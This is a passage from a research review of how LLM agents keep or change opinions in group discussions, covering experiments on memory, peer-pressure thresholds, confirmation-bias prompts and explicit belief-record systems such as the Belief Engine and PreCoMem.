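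The evidence for a lasting pull to the initial stance is weak. Probine and colleagues and Pokharel and Dantu found that including it barely improved their predictions. In a study by He and colleagues, most models showed a small pull, but only in discussions where the researchers had kept the agent's first message in the prompt. They did not test this pull on new runs. The evidence for model bias is stronger on contested topics, particularly for Llama 3.1, in which three research groups found a strong pull using different tasks and measures. The source of that pull is less certain, because agreement bias, double counting and scoring errors can all contribute to it.

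A prompt that tells agents to combine opinions makes them seem open to influence, while one that repeats a persona or shows agents their earlier answers may make them seem stubborn. If every run uses the same prompt, fitting cannot separate these effects from the agents' own tendencies, because the fitted weights include both. To separate them, researchers would need to start agents on both sides of the model's own opinion and change one part of the prompt at a time. They would also need to repeat the work on newer systems, since the most recent models described here date from 2025.

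## Experiments that change memory, prompts or peer pressure in groups

Fitted weights cannot separate an agent's own tendencies from the effects of its prompt and memory, but experimenters can test those effects by running the same discussion again with one condition changed. Any consistent difference in the outcome is an effect of that change, whatever update rule the agents follow. However, one change often brings others with it. For example, summarizing an agent's memory also shortens it, and adding opponents also increases the number of messages.

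### Opinions that move without a discussion

The most drastic change is to remove the other agents. In experiments first posted in 2023, Chuang and colleagues had ten agents running on GPT-3.5 discuss questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. In a control condition, agents with the same personas and initial opinions gave their opinion ten times without reading any messages. Their opinions still tended to move towards the truth. Since no other agent could have persuaded them, this shift is direct evidence of the kind of pull that Probine and colleagues had to infer from a term in a fitted equation.

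Chuang and colleagues also varied the agents' initial opinions. When all ten agents began by strongly agreeing (+2) that global warming is a hoax, their average opinion ended at −1.3. Averaging cannot produce this shift, since all ten started at +2. When all ten began by strongly disagreeing (−2) that global warming is real, their average moved only to −1.2. Both groups started with the same false view, but only the first gave it up, probably because of how the claim was worded.

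The same asymmetry appeared across all 15 topics. Groups that started evenly divided ended at −1.33 on false claims and +0.52 on true ones. The method of Brockers and colleagues would split these scores into an opinion of 0.93 in favour of the truth and a tendency of 0.41 to disagree with any claim. These figures are rough because the method assumes that the claims in each pair are exact negations, and some are not. Chuang and colleagues suspect that developers train models to refute falsehoods more than to endorse truths.

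### Full records and summaries

Chuang and colleagues ran each discussion with both of their memory designs, cumulative (full records) and reflective (summaries). They measured the remaining disagreement as the standard deviation of the ten final opinions, compared with 1.49 at the start. They also instructed some agents to show weak or strong confirmation bias.

| Claim | Confirmation bias | Disagreement left, cumulative memory | Disagreement left, reflective memory |
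|---|---|---|---|
| False | none | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| False | weak | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| False | strong | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| True | none | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| True | weak | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| True | strong | 1.52 | 1.65 |

Summaries left more disagreement in every row, by 0.17 on average. This could be because a summary drops other agents' arguments, or because the persona makes up more of the text when the memory is short. But the effect of summarising on persistence is still uncertain, because most of the differences are little larger than the standard errors, and Chuang and colleagues did not test them for significance. Also, with GPT-4 on the five science topics, summaries left more disagreement in three conditions and less in the other three.

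### Agents that see their own past opinions

Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that memory had a larger effect. Eighteen agents without personas decided whether to fund an item fully, partially or not at all. In each of 90 rounds, two randomly chosen agents read each other's opinions and wrote new ones, so each agent updated its opinion about ten times. In one version, an agent saw only its current opinion and its partner's. In the other, it also saw the opinions it had formed in its previous two interactions.

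When 16 of the 18 agents began in favour of full funding, more agents running on Llama 3 70B still favoured it at the end if they had memory. The final share in favour was 6.7% without memory and 28.1% with it for an item called "Thing A", 14.4% and 40.8% for affordable housing, and 2.2% and 12.5% for "destructive bombs". Memory therefore helped preserve even an opinion that agents would otherwise have dropped on ethical grounds. The results varied widely between the 20 simulations of each condition.

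Memory affected Mistral 7B differently. Support for fully funding affordable housing ended at about 28% with or without memory. For the neutral item, the share of agents giving no funding fell from 95.6% to 75.0% with memory, mostly because more agents chose partial funding. Cisneros-Velarde counted agents that declined to name an amount as giving no funding, so part of this drop may come from fewer agents declining.

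These agents saw only their recent opinions, so an agent's initial opinion soon dropped out of its memory unless later opinions repeated it. This kind of memory may therefore slow change without keeping the agent close to its initial opinion. Ten updates per agent are too few to tell whether the groups with memory would eventually have reached the same distribution as those without.

### Removing wrong answers from memory

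Remembering other agents' answers can do harm when those answers are wrong. In a standard debate on questions with known answers, every agent reads all the answers from the previous round before it answers again. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added a filter between rounds. In one version, the program removed the earlier answers that the model judged incorrect. In the other, the program kept only the answer with the lowest *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model.

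They justify the filter with a simple formula for the probability that an agent answers correctly after reading $N_e$ wrong answers:

$$P(\text{correct}) = e^{-\alpha N_e}$$

The constant α measures how easily errors mislead the agent. With α = 0.3, the agent's probability of being right is 100% after no wrong answers, 74% after one and 41% after three. Removing errors always helps under this formula, but only because the formula assumes it does. The formula also implies that an agent that reads nothing is certain to be right.

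The experiments, with three agents and two rounds, gave mixed results. The largest gain in percentage points was on competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where keeping only the lowest-perplexity answer raised accuracy from 71.2% to 80.2%. But a majority vote among six independent answers reached 82.0% without debate, so the filter mainly undid the harm debate had caused. On grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary debate scored 91.8%, compared with 83.6% for the vote, and both filters lowered debate's accuracy to 89.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained 6.6 percentage points on each of two 30-problem sets of competition problems, which is only two more problems solved per set.

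Some of the benefit may come from shorter prompts, since keeping one answer reduced the text by about 30%. Deleting the same number of answers at random would separate this effect from the removal of errors. Tian and colleagues did compare their filtering method with a debate in which each of six agents read answers from only two others. Filtering usually did better, but not for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics.

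The filters identified errors best on easy problems, where agents need them least. If the one answer that survives filtering is wrong, every agent reads only that answer in the next round. On a question of opinion, an agent that deletes the messages it judges mistaken may delete those it disagrees with, and its stance will then persist because it has removed the opposing messages.

### Instructions to be firm or open-minded

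Chuang and colleagues used confirmation-bias instructions to make agents disregard opposing views in this way. The strong version told agents to believe only information that supported their beliefs and to dismiss everything else. When agents had a cumulative memory, it roughly doubled the final disagreement. But agents did not follow it completely, because the average opinion in groups discussing false claims still moved from 0 to −0.9.

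Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, adjusted firmness in smaller steps. A *belief box* is a part of the prompt that lists an agent's beliefs, each with a strength from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Agents also received a level of open-mindedness from 1 to 5. Bilgin and colleagues describe the intended effect of an argument as

$$v' = v + \lambda a$$

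where $v$ and $v'$ are the strengths of a belief before and after the argument, $a$ is the force of the argument and λ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's open-mindedness. No program computes this sum. The model reads the debate and reports the new strength itself, so an agent's answer may partly reflect how it thinks an open-minded character should respond.

Llama-3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o mini took positions on 46 ethical cases in which people had argued over whether a professional rule applied. Each agent started with either the view that had won the human argument or the one that had lost, then read an argument for the other side. Agents instructed to be more open-minded changed their views more often, whether they read the winning argument or the losing one.

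The models' self-descriptions poorly predicted how often they changed their beliefs. On a personality questionnaire, Llama-3.3's open-mindedness score peaked at 77 out of 100 at level 3 and was 71 at level 5. Phi-4 scored only 56 at level 5, but it changed its beliefs more often than Llama-3.3 did at the two highest levels.

An agent's persistence also depended on its opponent's prompt. In all three models, persuaders weakened the target's belief more when their own belief box contained the view they were defending with strength 5 rather than strength 1. When the box contained the opposite view, a stronger belief made persuaders less effective in two of the three models. Giving all agents in an experiment the same strength of belief therefore affects both how persuasive they are and how much they resist persuasion.

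### Thresholds under peer pressure

Peer pressure can change a model's answer without any argument. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told a model that it had previously answered "Yes" or "No" to a question and what percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite. The model then had to give a final answer in one word. The researchers made up both the previous answer and the peers, so they could vary the disagreement from 0 to 100% and keep everything else the same.

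Gemini 1.5 Flash rarely switched when few peers disagreed, but its switching rate rose sharply over a narrow range of disagreement and then levelled off, forming an S-shaped curve. This kind of response can produce a tipping point in a group. By contrast, an agent that copied a randomly chosen peer would switch in 30% of cases when 30% of peers disagreed, and in 60% when 60% did.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked about values, beliefs, attitudes, opinions and intentions, and recorded the threshold at which the model switched half of the time, measured as the percentage of peers who disagreed with it. The first two columns below are their results for green energy, and the other two are calculated for this report. If a model is biased towards "Yes", it takes more opposing peers to switch it from "Yes" than from "No". The average of the two thresholds then indicates how strongly the model tends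 to keep its previous answer, and half the difference indicates the size of its bias towards "Yes".

| Question about | Threshold for leaving "Yes" (%) | Threshold for leaving "No" (%) | Average | Lean towards "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 84.9 | 63.1 | 74.0 | +10.9 |
| Beliefs | 68.9 | 68.1 | 68.5 | +0.4 |
| Attitudes | 62.9 | 92.5 | 77.7 | −14.8 |
| Opinions | 80.1 | 61.9 | 71.0 | +9.1 |
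| Intentions | 76.5 | 84.0 | 80.3 | −3.8 |

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that the model has two opposite hierarchies of stability, with values the hardest to change from "Yes" and among the easiest to change from "No". A difference in how strongly the model leans toward "Yes" on each type is enough to explain this reversal, because a stronger lean makes "Yes" harder to leave and "No" easier to leave. Averaged over the five types, the thresholds are nearly equal, at 74.7% for leaving "Yes" and 73.9% for leaving "No".

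The wording of the questions can account for much of the lean. Four of the fifteen questions on green energy asked about a reason as well as a view, such as "Is your feeling toward green energy positive because of its financial benefits?" A model that likes green energy for other reasons can answer "No" without contradicting itself. All four concerned attitudes or intentions, and the model switched from "No" only when 85 to 95% of its peers disagreed. On the other eleven questions, including those about attitudes and intentions that did not mention a reason, the threshold was between 55 and 75%.

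GPT-4o mini, tested only on the economic questions about green energy, generally switched when about 40 to 50% of its peers disagreed. One way to compare the models is by how many peers each model's previous answer is worth. At Gemini's threshold of 74%, 7.4 of ten peers oppose its answer and 2.6 support it, so its own answer counts for about 4.8 peers. At 45%, 4.5 peers oppose GPT-4o mini's answer and 5.5 support it, so its own answer counts for about minus one peer. Counting votes cannot explain why a model would abandon an answer that most of its peers share. GPT-4o mini may have preferred the other answer from the start, or it may have taken the request for a "final answer" as a hint that its first one was wrong.

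Thresholds also affect how long a divided group stays divided. If every agent needs 74% opposition to switch and sees the whole group, a 60/40 split is stable, because even the minority faces only 60% opposition. If every agent switches at 45%, agents on both sides of an even split keep switching. The split may last for a while even though hardly any agent keeps its opinion, so a stable group average is not evidence that individual opinions are stable.

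Mehdizadeh and Hilbert observed a similar threshold effect in networks of 100 Gemini agents answering the question about financial benefits. When 80% started with "No", the whole group agreed on "No" within four or five rounds in every network tested. When 80% started with "Yes", a fully connected group never reached agreement in ten runs. The model switched from "Yes" to "No" at 55% opposition but from "No" to "Yes" only at 95%, so a minority answering "No" withstood 80% opposition, while a minority answering "Yes" did not. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instead explain the result by saying that "Yes" is harder to change to "No", which contradicts their own thresholds for this question.

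The network still made a difference. In a ring-like lattice, where agents saw only their nearest neighbours, the "No" minority disappeared in every run, after 4.8 rounds on average. One likely reason is that some "No" agents faced more than 80% opposition from their neighbours, and each one that switched left nearby "No" agents more isolated.

### More opponents and more sources

Adding opponents has less effect when they debate the agent than when the prompt reports the percentage who disagree with it. Bilgin and colleagues gave one agent the correct answer to a multiple-choice question at the highest belief strength and had it debate one or three agents that shared the same wrong answer. They repeated the experiment with the ethical cases and up to four opponents. The table shows the percentage of agents that changed their belief after four rounds.

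| Model | Questions, 1 opponent | Questions, 3 opponents | Ethics, 1 opponent | Ethics, 2 opponents | Ethics, 3 opponents | Ethics, 4 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 18.4 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.3 |
| Phi-4 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 35.2 | 31.3 | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Bilgin and colleagues consider their peer-pressure hypothesis supported because group size affected how often agents changed their beliefs. But on the multiple-choice questions, all three models changed their beliefs less often against three opponents than against one. On the ethical cases, only Phi-4 changed its beliefs substantially more often against three. GPT-4o mini's increase was statistically significant by their test but smaller than one percentage point.

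Three agents that run on the same model and defend the same answer may make few arguments that one agent alone would not, so the extra opponents could mostly repeat the same points. The experiment also tested only agents that started on the correct or winning side, so it does not show whether they would have resisted a majority that was right.

Several accounts can also reach more readers than one, which makes it hard to tell whether the number of accounts itself matters. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, kept exposure equal. Twelve agents spent six rounds discussing a platform policy question, such as whether to label AI-generated content. After the first round, each agent saw four ordinary posts and one post from a campaign for or against the policy. The campaign posts came either from a single account or from four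 accounts in rotation, and the agents saw them 60 times in total either way. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance and tested seven small open-weight models.

In the four main models, agents ended 0.057 points closer to the campaign's position with four sources than with one, on a scale from −3 to +3. In three larger models, they ended 0.040 points further from it with four sources. Neither difference was statistically reliable, and the 95% intervals exclude an average advantage for four sources of more than about an eighth of a point. The comparison does not measure how far either campaign moved the agents. The experiment tests whether spreading a message over more accounts helps at equal reach, but not the effect of visible agreement among sources, because no agent saw several campaign accounts agree within one round.

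All four accounts also used the same argument. An agent that ignores repetition, as it should under the theory of novelty weights, would not have changed its opinion further when another account repeated the argument. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish such an agent from one that ignores who is speaking.

Usman and Williamson also compared agents that saw a feed of one another's most-liked posts with agents that saw only the topic. With the feed, the wording of the agents' final posts became slightly more similar in both the four main models and the larger models, but their opinions did not converge as clearly. The share of agents that stayed opposed to the campaign's assigned direction fell by 3.9 percentage points in the four main models, mostly because of Qwen 3.5 4B, and the change in the larger models was inconclusive.

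New arguments may influence a group more than new speakers do. In 2021, Betz ran simulations comparing passive agents, which only took up existing contributions, with agents that wrote new ones. The passive agents became polarised when they favoured arguments that fit their views or like-minded partners, as earlier mathematical models predict. When agents wrote their own contributions, the course of the discussion depended mainly on how they wrote them. Predicting where a group will end up therefore requires accounting for which arguments the agents will produce as well as how they weigh them.

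### Agreement produced by the task

GPT-4o mini behaved very differently across several of these experiments. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's test, it switched sides when about half of its peers disagreed, and in Tan and colleagues' test, it gave up most of its correct answers to knowledge questions. In Bilgin and colleagues' debates, it changed its belief in at most 3.2% of cases, although its instructions were to be very open-minded. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked it to take its peers' responses into account and allowed only "Yes" or "No". Bilgin and colleagues put a belief of maximum strength in the prompt and asked the model to rate that belief again. The questions also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt wording.

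Cisneros-Velarde's experiment varied the form of the answer while keeping the models and funding proposals the same. When Llama 3 agents wrote their opinions freely and 16 of 18 began in favour of fully funding "destructive bombs", 83% ended up giving them no funding, often on ethical grounds. When agents had to choose between full, partial and no funding, the negative description never moved them towards no funding. They usually agreed on partial funding, whatever the item was.

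In 63 combinations of item, reasons and starting opinions, the agents did not already agree. With the multiple-choice format and no memory, Llama 3 agents unanimously supported partial funding at the end of all 20 simulations in 52 of these combinations, and Mistral agents did so in 61. Showing agents their past opinions reduced these numbers to 42 and 46. Partial funding was an obvious compromise even in free text. When half of the Llama 3 agents began in favour of full funding for the neutral item and half in favour of none, 82% ended in favour of partial funding.

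## Tests of agents with a separate, explicit belief record

In several of the group experiments, whether agents kept their opinions depended on the answer format or one line of the prompt, and researchers could not inspect the step at which an opinion changed. Some researchers therefore use a program to update opinions and use the language model only to read messages and write replies.

### How the Belief Engine processes a message

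The Belief Engine of Yang and colleagues handles each message in five steps. A language model first splits the message into separate claims and marks each one as for or against the proposition. Anecdotes and rhetorical questions count too, once the model has rephrased them as plain statements. A scorer then gives each claim a strength between 0 and 1. Next, the program compares the claim with those already in memory. If it finds a near-duplicate on the same side, it keeps the stronger version active and archives the other. In the fourth step, it adds up the active claims in log-odds:

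$$L = \sum_i p_i \ln(1 + s_i v_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is +1 for a supporting claim and −1 for an opposing one, $s_i$ is the claim's strength, and $v_i$ is its weight. The weight equals the *anchoring* setting $a$ for arguments the agent starts with and the *uptake* setting $u$ for arguments that come up later. The program converts $L$ into a stance between −1 and 1 with the formula in the section on repeated arguments.

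Finally, the model writes a reply. Its prompt contains the recent conversation, a verbal description of the stance, and the strongest active claims, with supporting and opposing claims in the same proportion as in memory. The model cannot change the stance directly.

Suppose an agent with a stance of 0.60 and an uptake of 0.4 reads that compulsory voting restricts freedom and produces uninformed votes. The program records these as two opposing claims, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7. The claim about freedom is new, so it lowers the log-odds by ln(1 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.28. The claim about uninformed votes closely resembles a stored claim of strength 0.6, so the stronger version replaces it and lowers the log-odds by only 0.03 more. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 1.08, and the stance falls from 0.60 to 0.49.

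The rule favours many arguments over strong ones. With settings of 1 or less, two arguments of half strength always count for more than one of perfect strength. No single argument can more than double the odds at these settings, so even a decisive proof cannot settle a debate on its own.

### What uptake and anchoring change

In the test on compulsory voting described in the first section, raising uptake moved GPT-4o-mini's final stance from +0.81 to −0.49. When Yang and colleagues held uptake at 0.4 and varied anchoring, the final stance ranged from −0.37 with weak anchoring to +0.80 with strong anchoring, and Qwen and Gemma followed the same pattern.

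The formula alone accounts for most of this. In the uptake test, eight starting arguments with an anchoring of 0.7 produced an initial stance of +0.93, which implies an average argument strength of about 0.73. The last column shows how many more opposing than supporting arguments each final stance implies during the debate, assuming later arguments were equally strong. That column and the starting stances in the last two rows are calculations from the formula, not published results.

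| Uptake | Anchoring | Starting stance | Final stance | Surplus of opposing arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.93 | +0.81 | 7.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.93 | −0.49 | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.50 | −0.37 | 7.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.80 | 8.5 |

A surplus of about eight arguments roughly explains all four results. At the highest uptake, the final stances of Qwen (−0.96) and Gemma (−0.99) imply surpluses of about 13 and 16. All three models faced the same programmed opponent, so the differences in surplus probably come from the models' own replies. As written, the formula also counts an agent's own arguments as evidence, so an agent that defends its position with new arguments partly persuades itself.

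Stronger anchoring started the agent further from neutral but did not make it less responsive in log-odds, where it moved by 2.2 with strong anchoring and 1.9 with weak anchoring. At an uptake of 0.4, about 4 typical counter-arguments would bring the weakly anchored agent to neutral, compared with 17 for the strongly anchored one. This differs from anchoring as the rest of the report uses the term, because nothing pulls the stance back after it moves. It works like a large prior strength without forgetting, so it only delays a change of mind. A stance may still outlast a debate because the opponent runs out of new arguments.

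The settings also work when two agents debate each other. Yang and colleagues paired open-minded agents (uptake 0.4, anchoring 0.2) and stubborn ones (0.1 and 0.8) on ten topics, starting them at +0.75 and −0.75. On average, two open-minded agents closed about 1.1 of the 1.5 points between them, and two stubborn agents closed about 0.3. The change also varied by topic, with open-minded pairs closing 1.44 points on austerity but only 0.52 on whether homeopathy does more harm than good.

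### Recognising duplicates and counting claims

The program treats two claims on the same side as duplicates when their text embeddings are similar enough. The threshold was 0.80 in the tests of uptake and anchoring and 0.60 in the debates between open-minded and stubborn agents. A claim with a similarity of 0.7 to an earlier one would have counted as new evidence in the tests but as a repeat in the debates. The program filters an agent's own arguments more strictly, with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.45.

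In a controlled test, the filter kept the stance unchanged when an equivalent claim was repeated three or five times, as intended. Its effect in ordinary debates is less clear. Switching it on changed the final gap between opponents by an estimated 0.014 points, but the interval runs from −0.355 to 0.370, so the true effect could be large in either direction.

The tests of uptake and anchoring also used an older version of the update. When a stronger duplicate replaced a weaker one, the old program changed which claim was marked as active but did not update the log-odds total. In the example above, the repeated claim about uninformed votes would not have changed the total. An argument therefore kept counting at the strength of the version the agent heard first. Each replacement should have changed the total only by the difference between the two strengths, so the error may be small, but researchers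 generally cannot reconstruct the old trajectories from the final set of active claims. The current version recalculates the total from the active claims every time.

Splitting messages into separate claims had a much larger effect than the duplicate filter. Yang and colleagues compared agents that stored each claim separately, an average of 6.34 per message, with agents that stored each message as a single record. Splitting reduced the final gap between opponents by 1.09 points. The researchers point out that this comparison does not separate the benefit of structured records from the effect of having more records to count. With six times as many records, the rule would move an agent further even if the messages contained no more information.

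Splitting text into claims is also prone to error. In a check on 100 short texts that each made one argument, the extractor found several claims in 20. It identified the correct side in 94 of the 97 texts where it found a claim. A language model's scores for argument strength had almost no correlation with people's ratings of argument quality (0.09), while a small classifier trained on similar ratings reached 0.72. Even accurate ratings of quality do not measure how far an argument should change someone's mind.

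### Whether more convergence is better

The main comparison with ordinary agents covered 150 debates on five topics. In each debate, two agents running on GPT-5.4-mini started at +0.75 and −0.75 and exchanged messages for 15 rounds. Some agents used the Belief Engine, and others were prompted to reconsider their stance after each message, with or without a memory of retrieved arguments. A judge model scored the final texts without being told the method. The average gap was 0.53 for the Belief Engine, 1.12 for agents with the prompt alone and 1.02 for those that also had retrieved arguments.

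| Topic | Belief Engine | Prompt | Prompt and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 0.17 | 1.45 | 1.25 |
| Journalism subsidies | 0.81 | 1.02 | 1.28 |
| Compulsory voting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Atheism | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.77 |
| Libertarianism | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The Belief Engine had the smallest gap on every topic, although five topics are few to generalise from. Excluding the social media topic reduces its advantage over the prompt alone from 0.59 to 0.42 points. The anchoring setting had no effect in these debates because the program used the assigned stance of ±0.75 directly as the starting point.

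Yang and colleagues say that a smaller gap does not establish greater truthfulness, better reasoning or a closer resemblance to people. They also list excessive agreement among the known faults of language-model agents. The size of the gap depends on the uptake, which the researchers set to 0.2. A lower value would have left the opponents further apart. The gap also depends on splitting messages instead of storing them whole. If storing whole messages had widened the gap here as much as it did in the separate test, agents with the Belief Engine would have ended about as far apart as they began, and further apart than the prompted agents.

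A small gap can also mean that one side gave in. In an earlier set of debates on whether social media does more harm than good, four models used the Belief Engine with identical settings. The table shows the final stored stances, averaged over three debates per model.

| Model | Agent that started at +0.75 | Agent that started at −0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.36 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.84 | +0.95 |
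| Qwen 3.5 9B | −0.02 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.16 | +0.73 |

GPT-5.4-mini's agents ended in almost complete agreement because the opponent of the proposition became a strong supporter, whereas Qwen's agents converged near the middle. Gemma's agents, on average, swapped sides. All the models used the same update rule, so the differences must come from the arguments the models supplied and how the program recorded them. A separate belief record therefore does not remove model bias, because a model that writes more or stronger arguments for one side can still move both agents towards that side.

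### Recovering an agent's stubbornness

Akbar and colleagues tested their belief record in groups of twenty agents, using GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4, Llama-4-Scout and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The program converted a speaker's stored stance into one of nine descriptions, such as "genuinely torn and balanced", and the model wrote a short comment from it. In a second call, the model read the comment and returned a number between 0 and 1, which the program used to update the belief records of all nineteen listeners.

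They asked whether the prior strength κ that they had assigned to an agent was still detectable after its opinions had passed through language in this way. They assigned seven values of κ, from 0.5 to 32, and recorded 266,000 cases of one agent hearing another per model. They then solved the update rule for κ:

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{w\,(s-b') - \gamma m\,(b'-b)}{b' - \gamma b - (1-\gamma)\,b_0}$$

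Here $s$ is the speaker's stored stance, $m$ is the evidence the listener had gathered before the message, and the other symbols mean the same as in the theory of forgetting. The formula would give back the assigned κ exactly if $s$ were the number that the second call returned. Because $s$ is the stored stance instead, any error comes from writing and reading the messages.

For example, a listener with κ = 4 starts at 0.5 and hears its first message from a speaker at 0.80. If the second call rates the message at 0.85, the listener moves to 0.57. Using 0.80 in the formula instead gives a κ of about 3.3, so exaggeration in the messages makes listeners look more pliable than they are.

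The published estimates show the same distortion. The table gives the median for five of the seven values.

| Assigned κ | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 12.1 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 12.6 | 26.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | −0.1 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 14.0 | 28.7 |

The estimates ranked all seven values correctly for every model in every run. This is a fairly easy test, because each value is twice the previous one and each estimate draws on thousands of messages. It does not show that the method could tell an agent with κ = 8 from one with κ = 9. The size of the estimates is unreliable at the low end, where Llama's estimate of −0.1 is impossible for a real prior strength.

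### Disagreement with and without forgetting

The same researchers then tested whether groups that talk in sentences behave as the formulas predict, using the same mix of stubborn and pliable agents as in their simulation without a language model. With a forgetting factor of 0.7, disagreement lasted in all four models, and the final stances closely matched the Friedkin-Johnsen predictions ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 0.99).

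They repeated the experiment without forgetting on GPT-5.4-mini only. The final stances had a variance of 0.0001 (a standard deviation of about 0.01), compared with 0.053 (about 0.23) with forgetting. These variances are nearly identical to those from the simulation, so the conversation barely affected the result.

Without forgetting, the average relative error in the estimates of κ also rose from 0.49 to 1.41. Akbar and colleagues excluded cases in which the listener already nearly agreed with the speaker, because a message that barely moves the listener gives little information about stubbornness. With forgetting, 76% of cases were usable, but without it the agents agreed so quickly that only 12% were.

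### How small misreadings move a whole group

When all twenty agents were pliable (κ = 0.1), they reached consensus, as expected. Their initial stances averaged 0.50, so the consensus should have been close to that. GPT-5.4's groups ended there and GPT-5.4-mini's at 0.44, but Claude's ended at 0.15 and Llama's at 0.01, which is almost complete opposition to expanding the railway.

The records show how this happened because they include both each speaker's belief and what its listeners received. Llama's messages came across as slightly more opposed to the railway than the speakers were, whatever the speakers' stance. Claude's messages were distorted mainly when the speaker opposed the railway, with a stance of 0.35 received as 0.24. The two GPT models exaggerated in both directions, so their errors largely cancelled out.

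The update rule explains why a small error can have such a large effect. Suppose that every message arrives $d$ lower than the speaker's stance. Each message pushes the group's average stance down by $\eta d$, while the pull towards the initial average $\bar b_0$ grows as the group moves away from it. The two balance when

$$\bar b_0 - \bar b = \frac{w}{\kappa(1-\gamma)}\,d$$

With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, the factor in front of $d$ is 33, so a misreading of 0.01 would move the group by 0.33. With κ = 16, the factor is 0.2 and the group would move by 0.002. Akbar and colleagues do not give this formula, but it follows from the update rule. A real misreading varies with the stance, so the drift stops at a stance where messages arrive undistorted, or at the end of the scale.

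In the mixed groups, the stubborn agents' pull towards their initial stances kept the same misreadings from accumulating. This is a benefit of anchoring, but the rule also resists sound evidence that the initial stance was wrong, because it cannot distinguish that evidence from a misreading.

Akbar and colleagues attribute the drift to how the models transmit opinions, not to their views on the topic. Their experiment does not fully support this because it used only one question, and the railway was always the supported side. A mild preference for keeping the roads, or for the option presented second, could have shaped both the comments and the readings. Repeating the runs with the two options swapped would help separate these explanations. Brockers and colleagues used a similar check when they negated each statement.

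### Results that follow from the rule

Many of these results were certain in advance because researchers choose the update rule and then tell the model what stance to express. Higher uptake had to make agents more responsive, and removing forgetting had to make disagreement collapse. An earlier abstract by Yang and colleagues reported that the Belief Engine's stances moved more smoothly and reproducibly than those of agents that did their own updating. This also follows largely from the design, because a sum of many small, bounded contributions is unlikely to change suddenly.

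Yang and colleagues accept the objection. They claim to offer control over agents and a way to trace the agents' changes of opinion, not a model of natural belief. The arithmetic on the four final stances indicates that the claim of control is well supported. The design also makes changes traceable, because a researcher who sees an agent change sides can list the claims responsible, check their scores and recalculate the stance without any one of them. Researchers can't do this with a prompted agent, because its explanation of a change is just more generated text.

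The record can show that an argument had a strength of 0.9, but not whether it deserved that score, so a belief can be traceable and still wrong. The experiments also do not measure whether the records help researchers find mistakes. The most informative results are those that the rule did not guarantee, such as Claude's drift to 0.15 and the four models' different outcomes in the social media debates. These results concern how the models write and read, which the rule does not control.

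In some simulations, it is harder to tell what the rule contributed. *SCIOMIND* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pulls each agent's stance towards an anchor drawn from its memory and reports that this prevents a collapse into neutrality. The evidence is weak because the main text does not define the two configurations it compares, and the published algorithm differs from the published equations. In the equations, an agent at 0.8 treats a neighbour at 0.4 as if it were at 0.24, so social influence pulls opinions towards zero. If the program followed the equations, the collapse without anchoring was partly an artefact of this pull.

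### Memories that fade at different speeds

Personal assistants that store facts about a user over weeks or months have a related problem. They should not rewrite a profile because of one sarcastic remark, but they must update it when the user really changes. Tests of these assistants can have known answers, unlike debates about policy, so they can measure persistence and responsiveness separately.

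Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, give every stored belief about a user a confidence between 0 and 1. An observation that agrees with memory strengthens the matching belief. An ambiguous one becomes a guess, with a confidence between 0.50 and 0.70, and turns into an accepted fact only if later evidence raises it to 0.80. A guess based on inference fades if nothing supports it. After $n$ consecutive turns without support, its confidence has been multiplied by

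$$e^{-0.05\,n(n+1)/2}$$

This leaves 47% after five turns and 6% after ten. The decay speeds up with time, unlike exponential forgetting. Guesses based on something the user explicitly said can be exempt from the decay.

The program does not lower its confidence in an accepted fact just because the user stops mentioning it. When the user clearly contradicts the fact, the program lowers its confidence according to how severe the contradiction is and stores the new statement as a separate fact with a confidence of 0.85. It keeps the old fact in case the user changes back. The program is more cautious when many memories match the new statement equally well, since it may be comparing the statement with the wrong one.

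Zhong and colleagues tested PreCoMem on five dialogues they wrote, each 350 turns long, in which a user's attitude gradually reversed amid misleading chatter. After the change, PreCoMem's accuracy recovered to 84%, compared with 78 to 80% for three of the strongest rival systems. Without the stage for uncertain guesses, it reached 72%. Without the step that weakens contradicted facts, it reached 77% and took until about turn 320 to recover, compared with turn 250 for the full system. Storing weak evidence provisionally thus helped the system adapt, perhaps because individually weak hints could accumulate.

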